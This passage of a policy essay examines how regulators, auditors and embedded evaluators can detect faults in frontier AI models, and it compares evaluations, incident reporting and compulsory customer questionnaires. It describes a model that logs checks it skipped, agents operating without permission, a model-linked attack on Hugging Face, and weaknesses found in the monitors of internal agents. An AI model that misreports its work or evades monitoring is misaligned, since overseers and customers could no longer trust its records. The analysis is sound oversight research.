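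A trial with Google in the summer of 2026 offers a partial answer to the logging problem. The news digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested a small Gemini model inside a sealed part of Google's cloud. Google couldn't read AVERI's questions, and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. AVERI still had to trust Google's own services to certify that the sealed machine was running the agreed code.

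The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Most people who know how to test these models have probably entered into one by accepting some provider's API terms, so automatic disqualification would leave few qualified experts.

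Experts must stay independent during their appointment, but Article 3 contains no rule about the jobs they take afterwards. An expert who hopes to work for the provider later therefore has a reason to treat it leniently. By contrast, the outside lawyers who read the file for the provider must tell the Commission if they go to work for the provider within three years of the investigation.

The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the decision. It can choose experts from a standing list, advertise for them, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

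Deep evaluations also need a lot of staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluation group METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. Fifty assessments of that size would take about 30 people a year.

Checking whether a model skips a tool takes far fewer resources. The AI Office could do it with a few hundred documents and an ordinary paid account, without using Article 92. But the office would have difficulty choosing that test from the thousands it could run. The drafting firm knows which one to choose because its engineers have seen the fault.

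### Audits under American law

American lawmakers have mostly tried to create a profession of outside evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues call them independent verification organisations and list the laws and bills that covered them in October 2026. These are the main ones:

| Law or bill | Status in October 2026 | Must developers be evaluated? | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No named body, but auditors must be competent and financially independent |
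| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | No, it is a pilot for up to five evaluators | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Twice-yearly audits | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Yes, every six months | US Department of Commerce |

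Illinois is the only one of these states that requires a developer to let an auditor in. Its rule covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish a summary of each audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the developer must "retain" the auditor, so the company under audit chooses and pays its own auditor.

The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could comply fully while its model kept skipping citation checks, because the law doesn't cover such faults.

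California's SB 813 lets evaluators apply for an official designation if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to hire a designated evaluator. The designation might still become important if insurers or large customers begin to require it. A hospital, for example, could reasonably ask for such an evaluation before buying a triage product. Connecticut's pilot gives companies a different incentive, because those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A provider might then use that result to argue that the customer caused a fault.

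The federal proposals would require more, but only for catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 people. They object that this focus leaves out the more common harms that hospitals, employers and the public face. The drafting firm's fault is one of these more common harms. The Great American AI Act would also override some state AI laws, possibly including the one in Illinois.

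### Evaluators need the providers too

METR has been unusually frank about its dependence on AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission, and it sets out the terms on which the companies took part. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after they commented.

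METR wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and admitted that this had influenced the terms it offered and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR's admission is better evidence than the usual argument from incentives, because an evaluator has no obvious reason to invent such an admission. But the effect METR described was modest, and METR stood by its conclusions. It is also normal caution for an evaluator to leave out a claim it can't properly defend.

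The right to leave is more worrying, because any company could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and METR would have kept quiet about it. A company with something serious to hide would have had the most reason to withdraw. Four companies took part to the end, but outsiders can't know whether any others started and then left.

METR obtained better terms for its next large assessment, which it carried out inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

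METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator can evidently contradict a company it depends on, though nobody can tell whether METR would have been harsher with guaranteed access.

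#### Who may see the evidence

The redactions soon led Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of the British House of Commons, to ask Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, because the missing material could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

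Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic's reason justifies keeping the material from rival companies, but a confidential copy for a committee wouldn't reach them unless somebody leaked it. Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, gives a broader reason for showing the evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict is largely a judgement. Outsiders can't check that judgement without seeing the evidence behind it.

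Agreements with a provider can also limit what outside assessors publish. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can disclose that refusal.

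Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it has heard when it asks for confirmation. If only three people knew, OpenAI could easily guess who had talked. Embedded evaluators can therefore endanger their sources, just as the AI Office can endanger a customer by questioning a provider.

#### Who pays, who chooses and who can refuse

In October, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, only free tokens to use the model. AVERI also refuses money from frontier companies but accepts API credits from several of them.

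Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more than one reason to stay on good terms with a leading AI company. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

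Letting companies choose and pay their own assessors has caused problems before. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund and that a separate administrator choose the evaluator. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested a similar rule under which "auditees can pay but not select".

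Having a fund choose the evaluator would remove the incentive to please a client, but METR's experience suggests that money is only part of the problem. METR charged Anthropic nothing and still needed the company to give it access. The fund would achieve little if the provider could refuse access or decide what the evaluator may look at.

Companies do use that freedom. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they had six days on site and couldn't query the model involved. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

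Embedded evaluators have found real problems despite these limits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Customers could not have found them because they don't use those systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model can't reveal how a company uses its models internally or responds to warning signs. The argument is sound, although Apollo has an interest in it because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself.

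The same evaluators are unlikely to notice a fault in a legal-drafting product, because they study what happens inside the developer's offices and the checks are skipped in the firm's software.

### Making developers report

In their report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues favoured requiring developers to report incidents and letting downstream firms and users report them voluntarily. SB 53 broadly follows this pattern.

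Requiring developers to report faults helps their customers. If the AI Office asks about a fault that the provider had to report anyway, the question doesn't prove that a customer complained. If the provider kept quiet about a fault that its own support staff had discussed, the office has a clear breach to pursue.

The duty would help the drafting firm only if it covered much smaller faults than SB 53 does. Lawmakers could require each provider to send the authority a quarterly list of faults that, say, five or more customers had raised with its support team. If the support engineer's hint was right, the skipped checks might well appear on that list. Nobody would have to complain to an authority, and no single customer's ticket would stand out.

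Providers could undermine the list by recording fewer tickets or by describing every fault differently. The authority could make this riskier for them by comparing the list with a random selection of the original tickets. Some providers would also fail to report faults because they hadn't recognised them. OpenAI missed a fault this way when its staff discounted an early warning before the Hugging Face attack.

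The voluntary half of the scheme is supposed to catch what developers miss, but like a complaints channel, it relies on customers who are afraid to report their provider. Both halves could miss a fault that only dependent firms can see and that the provider hasn't recognised or has chosen not to record.

### Requiring every customer to answer

A complaint draws attention to a firm because most firms don't complain. If the AI Office required all of a provider's business customers to answer the same questions, the provider would learn nothing from the fact that the drafting firm had replied.

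Requiring the firm by law to answer the questionnaire would also address the confidentiality clause that may cover the support engineer's email. The clause allows disclosures required by law, so the firm could hand over the email if the questionnaire asked for any message in which the provider had admitted an undocumented fault.

The AI Act lets the Commission demand information from a model's provider but gives it no general power to question the provider's customers. Lawmakers could borrow one from EU competition law, which lets the Commission require companies across a whole sector to answer its questions and fine those that give misleading answers. The office would also have to get the customer list from the provider and check it against billing records, in case the provider had left out its unhappiest customers.

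#### How many customers to ask

Suppose a provider has 2,000 business customers, and half of those that have seen a fault would say so if they had to answer. In the earlier invented example, each had a 9% chance of complaining voluntarily.

| Customers who have seen the fault | Voluntary complaints | Questionnaire to 400 customers at random | Questionnaire to all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 50% |
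| 10 | 61% | 65% | More than 99% |

The figures are the chances that the office hears of the fault at least once. Asking a fifth of the customers is barely better than waiting for complaints, because four out of five witnesses never receive the form. For rare faults, the office should therefore ask every customer a few short questions. If each form took 30 minutes, 2,000 firms would spend a total of 1,000 hours, which is reasonable for a widely used model. If a provider has hundreds of thousands of customers, the office could ask every customer in medicine, law and finance, but only a sample of the rest.

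The assumption that half would admit the fault is a guess. A firm can safely write that it noticed nothing, because the office would find it very hard to prove otherwise. The drafting firm would also be admitting to its own false logs, so it would be more likely to answer honestly if it had protection like that given to American pilots who report their mistakes to NASA.

#### What to do with the answers

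The questions have to be broad because the office doesn't yet know what is wrong. The office could ask whether the model has ever recorded a step it didn't carry out. That question would cover both the drafting firm's citation checks and a hospital's drug checks. Software could sort the answers by model and type of fault.

The answers would be confidential but not anonymous, so a leak would still be dangerous. As with an anonymous tip, the office should use the answers only to decide what to test, and then run those tests with the provider's logging switched off. Even if the provider identified the firm, the firm could say it was required to answer.

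### Which faults would each method miss?

The table applies the methods to five faults, on the assumption that every customer receives the questionnaire and that developers must report minor faults as well as disasters.

| Fault | Commission's own tests | Audits and embedded evaluators | Developer's reports | Compulsory questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model skips a check in one long document out of sixty | Found if the office thinks of testing it | Probably missed | Found if enough customers contact support | Probably found |
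| The provider knew of a fault and left it out of the documentation | Missed by testing alone; support records could show it | Found only if the audit covers documentation | Missed if the provider hides it | Found if a customer has it in writing |
| AI agents misbehave inside the provider's own offices | Found only with deep access at the right time | Best chance | Found if staff recognise it | Missed |
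| The model fails only on one hospital's private records | Missed | Missed | Probably missed | Found if the hospital notices and admits it |
| The model gives subtly worse advice to some patients, and no customer notices | Found by a well-designed test | Found only if the evaluators study it | Found only if the developer tests for it | Missed |

A questionnaire is also slow. If the office sends one each year, a fault that appears at a random time will wait six months on average before anyone asks about it, and the provider may have replaced the model by then. Quarterly questionnaires would cut the average wait to about six weeks but take four times as much of customers' time. A complaint can reach the office on the day a customer finds the fault. Six weeks is too long for a hospital whose model has begun to skip drug checks, so the office would still need a channel that a customer afraid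 of its provider could use at once.
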